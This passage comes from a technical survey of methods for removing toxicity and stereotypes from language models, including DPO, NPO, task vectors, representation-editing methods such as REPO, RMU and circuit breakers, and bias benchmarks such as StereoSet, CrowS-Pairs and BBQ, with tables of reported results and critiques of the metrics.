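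| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10,000,000,000 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent, used here without a retain loss or KL term, eliminated toxic outputs by destroying the model. The model's perplexity was far higher than the roughly 50,000 per token it would have had if it had guessed uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Because none of its outputs counted as toxic, it would have seemed the best version to anyone who looked only at the percentage of toxic outputs, but its average toxicity score rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

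Subtracting the task vector cut toxic outputs to a sixth and raised perplexity by only 0.5. The random vector had no effect, so the benefit came from the direction of the change rather than from disturbing the weights. The advantage over non-toxic fine-tuning is less certain, since the difference is 8 toxic outputs per 1,000 versus 18. Detoxify is also not an independent measure, because its developers trained it partly on Civil Comments.

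The side effects were worse on a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) subtracted toxic task vectors from Llama 2 7B. Toxicity fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. The average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge dropped from 35.9 to 31.5.

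According to the paper, fine-tuning on toxic text changes more than toxicity. Some of the change would occur with almost any text, and subtracting it removes general ability. To separate the two, the researchers collected seven other versions of the model, fine-tuned on text such as physics books, novels and instructions. They identified directions in the weights that the toxic vector shared with these versions, removed them from the vector and subtracted only the remainder from the model. Toxicity fell to 32.1 on ToxiGen and 5.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, with average test scores of 34.2 and 34.7 for the two toxic vectors. The refinement needs enough other versions; with only two, it did much more damage to general ability.

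### Comparisons between the methods

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, compared NPO and DPO on toxicity directly. They trained both on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and measured average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Original | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
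| Gemma 2B | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.244 |

On GPT-2, the good answers made almost no difference. On Gemma, DPO halved the toxicity score while NPO barely changed it. On prompts from the same collection as the training data, NPO raised Gemma's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.247. Neither method lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Sepahvand and colleagues used both methods as baselines for their own new method, so NPO might do better with more tuning.

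Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, compared DPO, ascent with a retain loss, and SKU, which subtracts a harmful update from the weights much as a task vector does. They applied each method to four instruction-trained models, the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 and the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, while also training them on medical instructions. All three methods used 40,000 harmful examples or pairs. These are averages over the four models:

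| Version | Harmful answers | Medical exam accuracy | Medical summaries (overlap with reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8% | 41.0% | 0.149 |
| Medical training only | 17.7% | 41.7% | 0.260 |
| DPO | 1.3% | 42.8% | 0.184 |
| Ascent and retain loss | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.246 |
| SKU | 1.8% | 40.1% | 0.115 |

Medical training by itself made the models less safe, but all three methods left them safer than they were before that training. The methods differed little in exam accuracy. On the summaries, gradient ascent kept most of what the medical training had gained, DPO lost much of it, and SKU lost all of it. A retain loss on the right kind of text can evidently limit the damage that gradient ascent does to a model's other abilities.

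This comparison used an output filter that favoured gradient ascent. When the ascent-trained model's output probabilities were close to uniform, a program replaced the output with a fixed refusal, so users would not have seen the gibberish. A developer can add the same check to a real system, but the refusal then comes from the program, not the model.

Neither comparison included Quark, so its place in the final table is based on separate experiments. If good and bad answers to the same prompts are available, DPO is the most sensible starting point, because it reduced harmful output on the newer models in both comparisons. If only bad examples are available, NPO with a retain loss is safer than plain ascent, but it may achieve little. A task vector suits a quick trial when toxic text is plentiful. Quark is suitable when there is a trustworthy scorer but no collected examples. All five methods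 need a scorer or human raters to check the result.

| Method | Data needed | Scorer during training | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | Prompts; the model writes its own examples | Yes, in every round | High: about 100 GPU hours for GPT-2 large | Text whose toxicity the scorer underrates |
| Gradient ascent | Harmful answers, plus ordinary text to hold the model in place | No | Low: about 1,000 small batches in 2023 | Gibberish, even on ordinary prompts |
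| NPO | The same as for ascent | No | Low: ascent plus the original model's probabilities for the harmful answers | Little effect on some models; depends on b |
| DPO | A good and a bad answer to each prompt | No, once the pairs exist | Moderate: two answers per example, plus the cost of making pairs | Good training scores but unchanged output; too many refusals |
| Task vector | Toxic text, without prompts or pairs | No, but choosing λ requires tests | Low: one ordinary fine-tuning run and a subtraction | Loss of general ability along with the toxicity |

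## Editing the model's internal representations

DPO can make a model far less toxic while leaving the parts that generate toxic text almost unchanged. This finding led researchers to train not only on the model's output but also on its representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it makes a prediction. REPO, a 2026 method of this kind, made two small models slightly less toxic than DPO did, and GPT-2, the model tested for fluency, lost almost none. Objectives borrowed from work on removing dangerous knowledge have done worse.

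### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 processes text in layers. Each token has a running representation, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. One part of each layer, the MLP, consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and together the neurons add

Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

to the residual stream x. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text so far, a number mᵢ known as its activation. The value vector determines what the neuron adds. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero.

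A neuron's value vector v makes some words more likely and others less likely. If the neuron's activation is m and a word's embedding is e, the neuron multiplies that word's weight in the softmax by exp(m · (e · v)), ignoring the effect of later layers. For example, if e · v is 0.5 for a swearword, the neuron multiplies the word's weight by 2.7 when m is 2, but by only 1.1 when m is 0.2. A model can therefore stop using a value vector by lowering the neuron's activation, without changing the vector itself.

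Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for value vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies a representation by one learned vector, to recognise toxic comments from their final-layer representations. The probe correctly classified 94% of held-out comments from a Jigsaw dataset, so they took its vector as the model's direction of toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) For example, one vector in layer 19 promoted swearwords, and one in layer 12 promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

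To check that these vectors contribute to toxic output, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the final-layer representation during generation. They used the 1,199 "challenge" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which are especially likely to produce toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with the layer-19 vector and to 0.245 with the probe's own vector. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

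They then trained the model with DPO. For each training pair, GPT-2 continued a Wikipedia sentence twice, once normally and once while PPLM steered it towards the probe's toxic direction. This produced 24,576 pairs, though training needed only about 6,000. DPO cut toxicity to 0.208, but all the model's parameters, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals.

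The activations had changed more. Lee and colleagues found that the toxic neurons now responded less because small changes in many earlier value vectors added up to an offset that moved the residual stream out of the region where those neurons respond. Most of the earlier value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function, σ, gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a shift by a negative number reverses it.

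Because the toxic vectors were still there, a small edit to the trained model restored its toxicity to 0.458, slightly above the original level, without further training or any change in perplexity. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes such small, scattered changes because its objective keeps the model close to the reference model.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons accounts for DPO's effect. (Andrew Lee, first author of the earlier study, is also an author of this one.) Using activation patching, they set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity with Detoxify. If the toxic neurons were responsible for the whole reduction, patching them would reproduce it.

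It reproduced only a small part. These are the results for the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were most aligned with toxicity:

| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
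| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

A stricter selection, limited to neurons whose value vectors promote recognisably toxic words, explained between 0.4% and 20%.

The rest of the reduction came from small shifts throughout the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less in the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity had value vectors pointing away from it, and these neurons became more active. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that reduced toxicity, it fell further than with DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral, and not quite as far on Llama and Gemma. This isn't surprising, since they had selected these neurons for shifting away from toxicity.

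Their second experiment is a stronger test because it didn't use any activations from the DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the value vector. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score on all four models, but it reduced text quality somewhat. On Llama, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

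The two studies partly agree. Lee and colleagues had already described an offset spread over many neurons, but they thought it worked mainly by keeping the toxic neurons from activating. They studied only GPT-2, the model in which toxic neurons account for the largest share of DPO's effect. Neither study found that DPO removes the toxic value vectors. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between value vectors before and after DPO in all four models, so DPO suppresses toxic output without erasing these vectors. They argue that because the protection is spread so thinly, a small disturbance anywhere in the model could undo it, though they didn't test this.

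Both studies also treat toxicity as a single direction, which is probably too simple. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

### RMU and circuit breakers

If training on outputs leaves harmful representations in place, an obvious alternative is to train on the representations themselves. The best-known method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and computer attacks. Let h(t) be the new model's representation of token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the original model's. RMU minimises

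Σ ‖h(t) − c · u‖² over the forget set + α · Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

The vector u is a random unit vector, chosen before training and then fixed, and c sets the target's length. The first term pushes the representation of every token in harmful text towards this same meaningless target, while the second keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes an adaptive version, which makes the target's length proportional to that of the original representation.

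An early version of the method, called CUT, chose its direction less arbitrarily, by taking the difference between the model's representations of two prompts, one describing it as a novice in a dangerous subject and the other as an expert. On Zephyr 7B, CUT lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell much more, so the edit also removed harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which does little to help the model distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

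*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as still among the most widely used unlearning methods, but criticises it for collapsing all the forget-set representations into one point. This is a serious drawback when unlearning toxicity, because a model that can no longer distinguish one rude sentence from another also can't tell what the sentence is about, and so can't continue it sensibly.

Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, don't need a random target. For each token of a harmful answer, the loss is

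max(0, cosine similarity of h(t) and h₀(t))

The first term of the loss falls to zero once the model's new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the original. Without the floor at zero, training would keep pushing until the two pointed in opposite directions. A second term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. Zou and colleagues found that this loss balanced safety and ability better than training toward a random target vector, whose length needed extensive tuning.

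If the model already refuses harmful requests, training on a request followed by a harmful answer would mix the representations behind refusal with those behind harm. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. They also put examples of refusals in the retain set. Compliance with ordinary harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model, fell from 12.4% to 1.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 57.8% to 4.9% on Mistral 7B. Scores on a test of conversation hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral.

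Like gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breakers do not train the model on what to write instead of the harmful output. This is acceptable when the output is bomb-making instructions, since the method has worked if the assistant becomes incoherent partway through. It is a problem for detoxification, where a model continuing an angry sentence still has to write something coherent.

### How REPO works

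In Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO), Sepahvand and colleagues train the model until its representations of a toxic continuation resemble those of a clean continuation of the same prompt. They use the 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues generated for DPO.

The method adds a discriminator, a very small network attached to the model's final layer. For each token, it receives the model's representation and estimates the probability q that the token belongs to a toxic sequence. The language model learns to make this impossible to tell. One training step goes as follows:

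1. Run the model on a batch of prompts, each once with its clean continuation and once with its toxic one, and collect the final-layer representation of every token.
2. On the clean sequences, compute the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's at every position.
3. Have the discriminator classify every token from both kinds of sequence, and compute its error.
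4. Update the discriminator to reduce its error.
5. Update the language model to reduce the KL divergence and increase the discriminator's error.

The language model therefore minimises

α · L_KL − (1 − α) · L_disc

L_KL is the average divergence per token on clean text. L_disc is the average of −log q for tokens in toxic sequences and −log(1 − q) for tokens in clean ones. Because of the minus sign, the language model is trained to maximise L_disc, while the discriminator is trained to minimise it.

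A gradient reversal layer between the two networks lets a program compute both updates in one backward pass. The layer passes representations to the discriminator unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back to the language model. The program must then add L_disc to the loss, because subtracting it would cancel the layer's minus sign.

Suppose the discriminator has only one layer, q = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), where w is its weight vector and h is a token's representation, and it gives a token in an insult q = 0.9. Moving h further along w would make the insult easier to recognise, so the reversed gradient moves h the other way, towards the clean side. It also has the unwanted effect of moving the representations of clean tokens towards the toxic side. The KL term limits this effect by penalising any change in the model's predictions after clean text, so most of the movement is in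 the toxic representations. If the discriminator can no longer tell toxic tokens from clean ones, it gives every token q = 0.5, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69, per token.

This changes the output because the model computes its logits directly from the final-layer representation. If the representation after "you are an idiot and" matched the one after "you are a nurse and", the model would give the same probabilities for the next word, so that word couldn't depend on the insult. In practice, training only approximates such a match, and a small discriminator may miss differences that the rest of the model can still use.

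The clean and toxic sequences begin with the same prompt, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the prompt's tokens have identical representations in both and the discriminator can't learn anything from them. The adversarial term therefore acts only after the continuations diverge, while the KL term keeps the prediction for the first new word close to the original. This means REPO's objective trains the model more to avoid continuing toxic text than to avoid the first toxic word after a neutral prompt, although what the model learns may carry over to that case.

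Sepahvand and colleagues used α = 0.2 for both GPT-2 models and 0.5 for Gemma 2B. The paper's main text defines α as the weight of the KL term, but its appendix defines it as the weight of the discriminator term. The KL term's weight for GPT-2 could therefore be either 20% or 80%, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code.

### What REPO achieves

On GPT-2 small, REPO cut the average Perspective score on the challenge prompts from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity on WikiText barely moved. Sepahvand and colleagues also trained several reduced or alternative versions:

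| Version of GPT-2 small | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary training on the clean continuations | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO with a one-layer discriminator | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO | 0.191 | 28.2 |

Ordinary training on the clean continuations barely reduced toxicity and made the model much worse at predicting real text. This is probably because GPT-2 had generated the continuations by always choosing the most probable word, so training on them made it overconfident. A KL term avoids this by training the model to match the original's whole distribution, not just its most probable word. SURE, an earlier erasure method that some of the same researchers developed for image classifiers, also uses a discriminator, but REPO did better on both measures.

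The discriminator must be able to distinguish toxic from clean text, because the language model learns to remove only what the discriminator detects. Using a discriminator with two layers instead of one reduced toxicity by a further 0.05. The extra layer adds negligible computation because the hidden layer has only 16 units.

Sepahvand and colleagues credit much of REPO's precision to judging each token separately. When they instead gave the discriminator averages over short segments of text, the changes in the model's representations spread across neighbouring tokens, whereas standard REPO had changed mainly the toxic ones. The balance between toxicity and fluency also got worse. Their explanation is plausible, because averaging makes one insult count against a whole segment, but the evidence is thin. The paper illustrates the spread with a single prompt and gives no toxicity or perplexity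 figures for this version.

On two larger models, Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with RMU and circuit breakers as well as DPO:

| Model | Original | RMU | Circuit breakers | DPO | REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.332 | 0.224 | 0.206 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.486 | 0.356 | 0.412 | 0.244 | 0.215 |

RMU and circuit breakers did worse than DPO on both models, so editing representations is not an advantage in itself. RMU's output on toxic prompts was largely unintelligible. Circuit breakers cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.281 to 0.120 on prompts like those in the training data, almost as low as REPO's 0.116. Much of that benefit disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts.

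REPO's lead over DPO is small, at 0.018 on GPT-2 medium and 0.029 on Gemma, and Sepahvand and colleagues tuned and ran all the methods themselves. These scores alone would hardly justify REPO's added complexity. The stronger argument for REPO is that it resisted attacks and retraining better than DPO did.

REPO's training did not use Perspective directly, but it was not fully independent of it. The toxic continuations came from a model steered by a probe that Lee and colleagues had trained on comments from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. The study collected no human ratings, and none of its models had been instruction-tuned.

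It is also unclear how much REPO erases. It changed the weights more than DPO or NPO did, especially in the later layers. Yet the key and value vectors most aligned with toxicity hardly changed, with cosine similarities very close to 1, much as after DPO. REPO changed how strongly those neurons responded considerably more than DPO did. "Erasure" here means that the discriminator can no longer tell toxic text from clean text in the final layer, although the vectors that Lee and colleagues found are still in the model.

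### Toxicity directions that differ between layers

REPO's discriminator uses only the final layer, but results from Atil and colleagues give a reason to work on several layers at once. They trained separate linear probes for toxicity at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar toxicity directions, but the cosine similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of layers, so a direction that marks toxicity in layer 5 may be of little use in layer 25. Directions were more similar among the later layers than among the early ones.

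This may explain why their objective for dangerous knowledge, a variant of RMU, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. It pushes representations towards one random direction and takes no account of where toxicity lies. Their objective for toxicity uses the probes instead. If wᵢ is the probe's direction at layer i and hᵢ the model's representation of the last token of a toxic text, the forget loss is

Σᵢ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

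Each term is zero when the representation is at right angles to that layer's toxicity direction. Unlike RMU, this leaves the rest of the representation alone, so it can in principle still encode what the text is about. Squaring makes the loss penalize overshooting in the "anti-toxic" direction equally. A retain loss on WikiText keeps the representations of ordinary text pointing in the same direction as before.

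Atil and colleagues applied the loss to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. Toxicity fell by 6–24% on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In tests on Llama, changing only one or two layers had almost no effect. Changing three or more reduced toxicity more on average, particularly if they included middle and late layers. But results varied widely between groups of the same size, so the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number.

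The weight of the retain loss, which balances retaining against forgetting, also varied widely between models. The program adjusted it during training, and it ended at 0.41 for OLMo 3, 5.7 for Qwen 2.5, 43 for Llama and 78 for Mistral, so a value that suits one model could evidently be far off for another.

To compare methods that trade toxicity against ability, Atil and colleagues propose a combined score called S-unlearning. For toxicity, it is

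S = (1 − toxicity) · (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on MMLU. Each question has four options, so the second factor is 0 when accuracy is at or below 25%, the level expected from guessing, and 1 when every answer is correct. Gradient ascent can produce a model that outputs only gibberish, and such a model scores 0 even if its output contains nothing harmful.

A model with a toxicity of 0.30 and an accuracy of 64% has a score of 0.70 · 0.52 = 0.364. If unlearning cuts toxicity to 0.10 and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.468. But if accuracy also falls to 55.3%, the score returns to 0.364. Under this formula, losing almost nine points of accuracy cancels out the benefit of removing two thirds of the toxicity. Many developers would reject that trade-off, so toxicity and accuracy should be reported alongside the score.

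The scores for toxicity were:

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Multi-layer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Only Llama improved much. The other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03, which is small enough that another training run might give a different result. Both versions of RMU scored no better than the original model, and usually slightly worse. The score is useful for comparing versions of one model, but it depends too heavily on general ability to compare different models. For example, the original Qwen already scores as high as Llama does after unlearning.

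The choice of toxicity classifier also favours the multi-layer objective, because Atil and colleagues trained their probes on annotated text from the TRuST dataset and measured toxicity with a classifier from the same project. RMU does not have this advantage because it uses no toxicity labels.

### Interventions during generation

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and edit its representations only during generation, as PPLM did in 2019. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It scores each head by an estimate of how far its output is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, then shifts the highest-scoring heads away from toxic text. The global mode always adds the same vector, the average difference between clean and toxic paraphrases. The local mode builds a vector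 mainly from the examples most similar to the current input. On Llama 3 8B, with 36 heads and prompts derived from ToxiGen, the global mode cut the Detoxify score from 0.250 to 0.183 and left perplexity at 13.0. The local mode reached 0.173 using 256 similar examples, but perplexity rose to 14.8, and searching for the examples slows the model down. With 64 or 128 examples, it did worse than the global mode on both measures.

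Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, work on the final layer. They calculate which changes in the representation would most affect the probability of toxic words, and combine the main directions into a toxic subspace. During generation, they remove part of whatever lies in that subspace:

h_new = h − β · P · h

Here P picks out the component of h inside the subspace, and β sets how much of it to remove. On Mistral 7B, with β = 0.5, toxicity fell from 50.4% to 31.4% and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. A version that intervened more strongly when a classifier predicted toxic output lowered toxicity further, to 28.6%, and raised perplexity less, to 8.6. But on GPT-2 medium, the basic method barely reduced toxicity, from 54.3% to 53.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues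 nearly halved toxicity in the same model by subtracting a single vector at its final layer.

Strength is the main setting to watch in all these interventions. When Wang and colleagues doubled the strength on 72 heads of Llama 3 8B, toxicity on another set of prompts fell from 0.323 to 0.011, but perplexity rose from 14.0 to 29.9 and a language-model judge's fluency rating dropped from 1.28 to 0.45. They also tried to make the change permanent by fine-tuning the selected heads. Without steering, this lowered toxicity only from 0.250 to 0.220, which is less than the variation of 0.034 they report for the original model.

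## Unlearning stereotypes

Unlike detoxification, which can aim for zero toxic output, debiasing has to aim for balance, because a model that stops linking nurses with women may start linking them with men. BiasUnlearn, a 2025 method that checks for such reversals during training, brought two open models close to balance on StereoSet, a widely used test of stereotypes. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training data also came from StereoSet and the test has serious faults.

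### Why the target is different

Suppose a model continues "The nurse picked up" with "her" 60% of the time and "his" 20%. If "her" is in the forget set, NPO and similar losses keep falling as training moves probability from "her" to "his". Training passes 40% each and can continue to 20% for "her" and 60% for "his", which is as biased as the original. Liu and colleagues observed this problem when they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. The model's preference for stereotypes kept falling with every round of training, so only precise settings would have stopped it at an even balance.

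They define a debiased model as one that gives any neutral word w the same probability whichever group the text x mentions:

p(w | x, group 1) = p(w | x, group 2)

For example, "caring" should be equally likely after "The mother was" and "The father was". Most tests check something simpler.

### StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ

StereoSet contains 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion, written by US crowdworkers for Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*. Each item offers three ways to complete a text. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", they are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). Half the items have a blank like this one, and the other half ask which whole sentence should come next. There are three measures:

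- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- ICAT combines the two:

ICAT = LMS · min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Llama 3 8B has an LMS of 94.08 and an SS of 67.69, so its ICAT is 94.08 · 32.31/50, or about 60.8. A model that chose at random would score 50, and one that always chose the stereotype would score 0. From Llama's scores, moving SS one point closer to 50 raises ICAT by 1.9, while losing a point of LMS lowers it by only 0.65. ICAT would therefore stay the same if a method lost almost three points of LMS for each point it moved SS toward 50, so ICAT should be reported with LMS and SS.

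*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including age and disability. The sentences in each pair differ only in the group they mention. For example, one pair describes a discovery as surprising from a female astrophysicist, then from a male one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotypical sentence as more likely, and the ideal is 50.

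Nangia and colleagues designed the scoring for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The method hides each word that the paired sentences share, one at a time, but never the words that identify the group, so a sentence about John doesn't score higher just because John is a common name. Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to do this for models that read from left to right, as GPT-2 and Llama do. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can score such models by log-probability instead. Using the probability of the whole sentence, however, gives common names an advantage again.

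*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a model's answers instead of its probabilities. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a sentence that determines the answer. BBQ also asks who is good at maths, so a model that picks the girl every time doesn't count as stereotyping.

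The bias score for disambiguated questions is

s = 2 · (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

For ambiguous questions, the score is the same quantity multiplied by 1 − accuracy, because biased answers do more harm when they are frequent. If a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with "unknown" 60 times, the stereotyped person 30 times and the other person 10 times, its score is (2 · 30/40 − 1) · 0.4 = 0.2. A model that always answered "unknown" would get the ideal score of 0 but answer every disambiguated question wrong, so accuracy on those questions matters too.

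The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 chose the stereotyped person in up to 77% of their errors on ambiguous questions. When the context made the answer clear, the models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the correct answer matched the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero doesn't prove a model unbiased, because most categories have only 25 templates and all the templates concern stereotypes in the English-speaking United States.

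### Does a score of 50 show fairness?

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined random samples from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and found faults in almost every pair. They estimate that 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank pairs, 0% of its next-sentence pairs and 3% of CrowS-Pairs are sound. Ignoring typos and similar slips raises these figures only to 10%, 9% and 7%. The paper's title refers to an item, supposedly about race, that begins with someone who likes Norwegian salmon. A pair in CrowS-Pairs compares a Scottish horse with an American one.

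Crowdworkers had been much more lenient than Blodgett and colleagues, who required a pair to express a recognisable, harmful stereotype and change nothing else. In checks by Nangia and colleagues, crowdworkers accepted 80% of a sample from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of a sample from StereoSet.

Because of some of the faults, an unprejudiced model shouldn't score 50. In one CrowS-Pairs item, Vince has very little money because he is either "poor" or "rich", and any competent model will rate "poor" as more likely. If the stereotyped version made more sense in a fifth of the pairs for reasons like this, a fair model would choose it every time in those pairs, split the rest evenly, and score 60. Training that model down to 50 would make it favour anti-stereotypes in 62.5% of the remaining pairs. Nobody knows the real proportion, and Blodgett and colleagues point out that neither dataset was balanced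 to make 50 the unbiased score.

A strongly biased model can also score 50. The score measures how often a model prefers the stereotype, not by how much, so a model that strongly prefers the stereotype for half the groups and just as strongly prefers the opposite for the other half would score 50. Nangia and colleagues therefore also expect an unbiased model to be about equally confident in both sentences.

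StereoSet is also limited because it compares two descriptions of one group. Blodgett and colleagues give the example of a mother who is either caring or mean. Suppose a model gives both words a probability of 2% after "The mother was", but gives "caring" only 0.5% after "The father was". StereoSet would show no preference in the sentence about mothers, yet the model is four times as likely to call a mother caring as it is to call a father caring. The definition from Liu and colleagues rules out this inequality, but StereoSet, their main test, can't detect it.

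The score also depends on the format of the test items. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) measured an SS of 50.16 for the smallest GPT-2 on StereoSet's next-sentence items and 61.68 on its fill-in-the-blank items, so the same model looks fair in one format and biased in the other. A score well above 50 is a reason to investigate a model, but a score of 50 is weak evidence that it is fair.

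### Earlier unlearning methods

PCGU, or partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning, was an early attempt to change only the weights responsible for a bias. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, introduced it for masked models. Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, adapted it to left-to-right models with the help of BBQ:

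1. Take an ambiguous question and label the two people A and B.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the stereotyped answer's letter, and do the same for the other letter. This gives two gradients.
3. Divide the weights into rows and compare the two gradients for each row by cosine similarity.
4. Select the rows with the lowest similarity, between 20% and 40% of the total, and adjust only those to make the stereotyped answer less likely.

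A row that affects both answers in the same way probably helps the model process the question in general. A row that affects them differently helps it choose between the two people, so PCGU treats it as a likely source of bias. Dige and colleagues used letters because "man" and "woman" can have different numbers of tokens, which makes their gradients hard to compare. Using letters assumes that the model connects each letter with the right person.

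They compared PCGU with subtracting a task vector, which they made from stereotypes in StereoSet and hostile comments in Civil Comments and applied with λ = 0.6. These are the results for two of their four models:

| Model | Version | CrowS-Pairs score (ideal 50) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | Original | 67.0 | 14.32 |
| | PCGU | 56.5 | 17.08 |
| | Task vector | 60.6 | 14.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 66.7 | 8.79 |
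| | PCGU | 61.3 | 10.80 |
| | Task vector | 58.8 | 8.89 |

PCGU raised perplexity by about a fifth on both models, probably because its objective concerns a single token and has no term to preserve the model's other behaviour. It was also hard to tune. On Llama 2, bias fell sharply when PCGU changed 25% of the rows, rose slightly at 30% and then fell again. Changing the task vector's strength had a more gradual effect.

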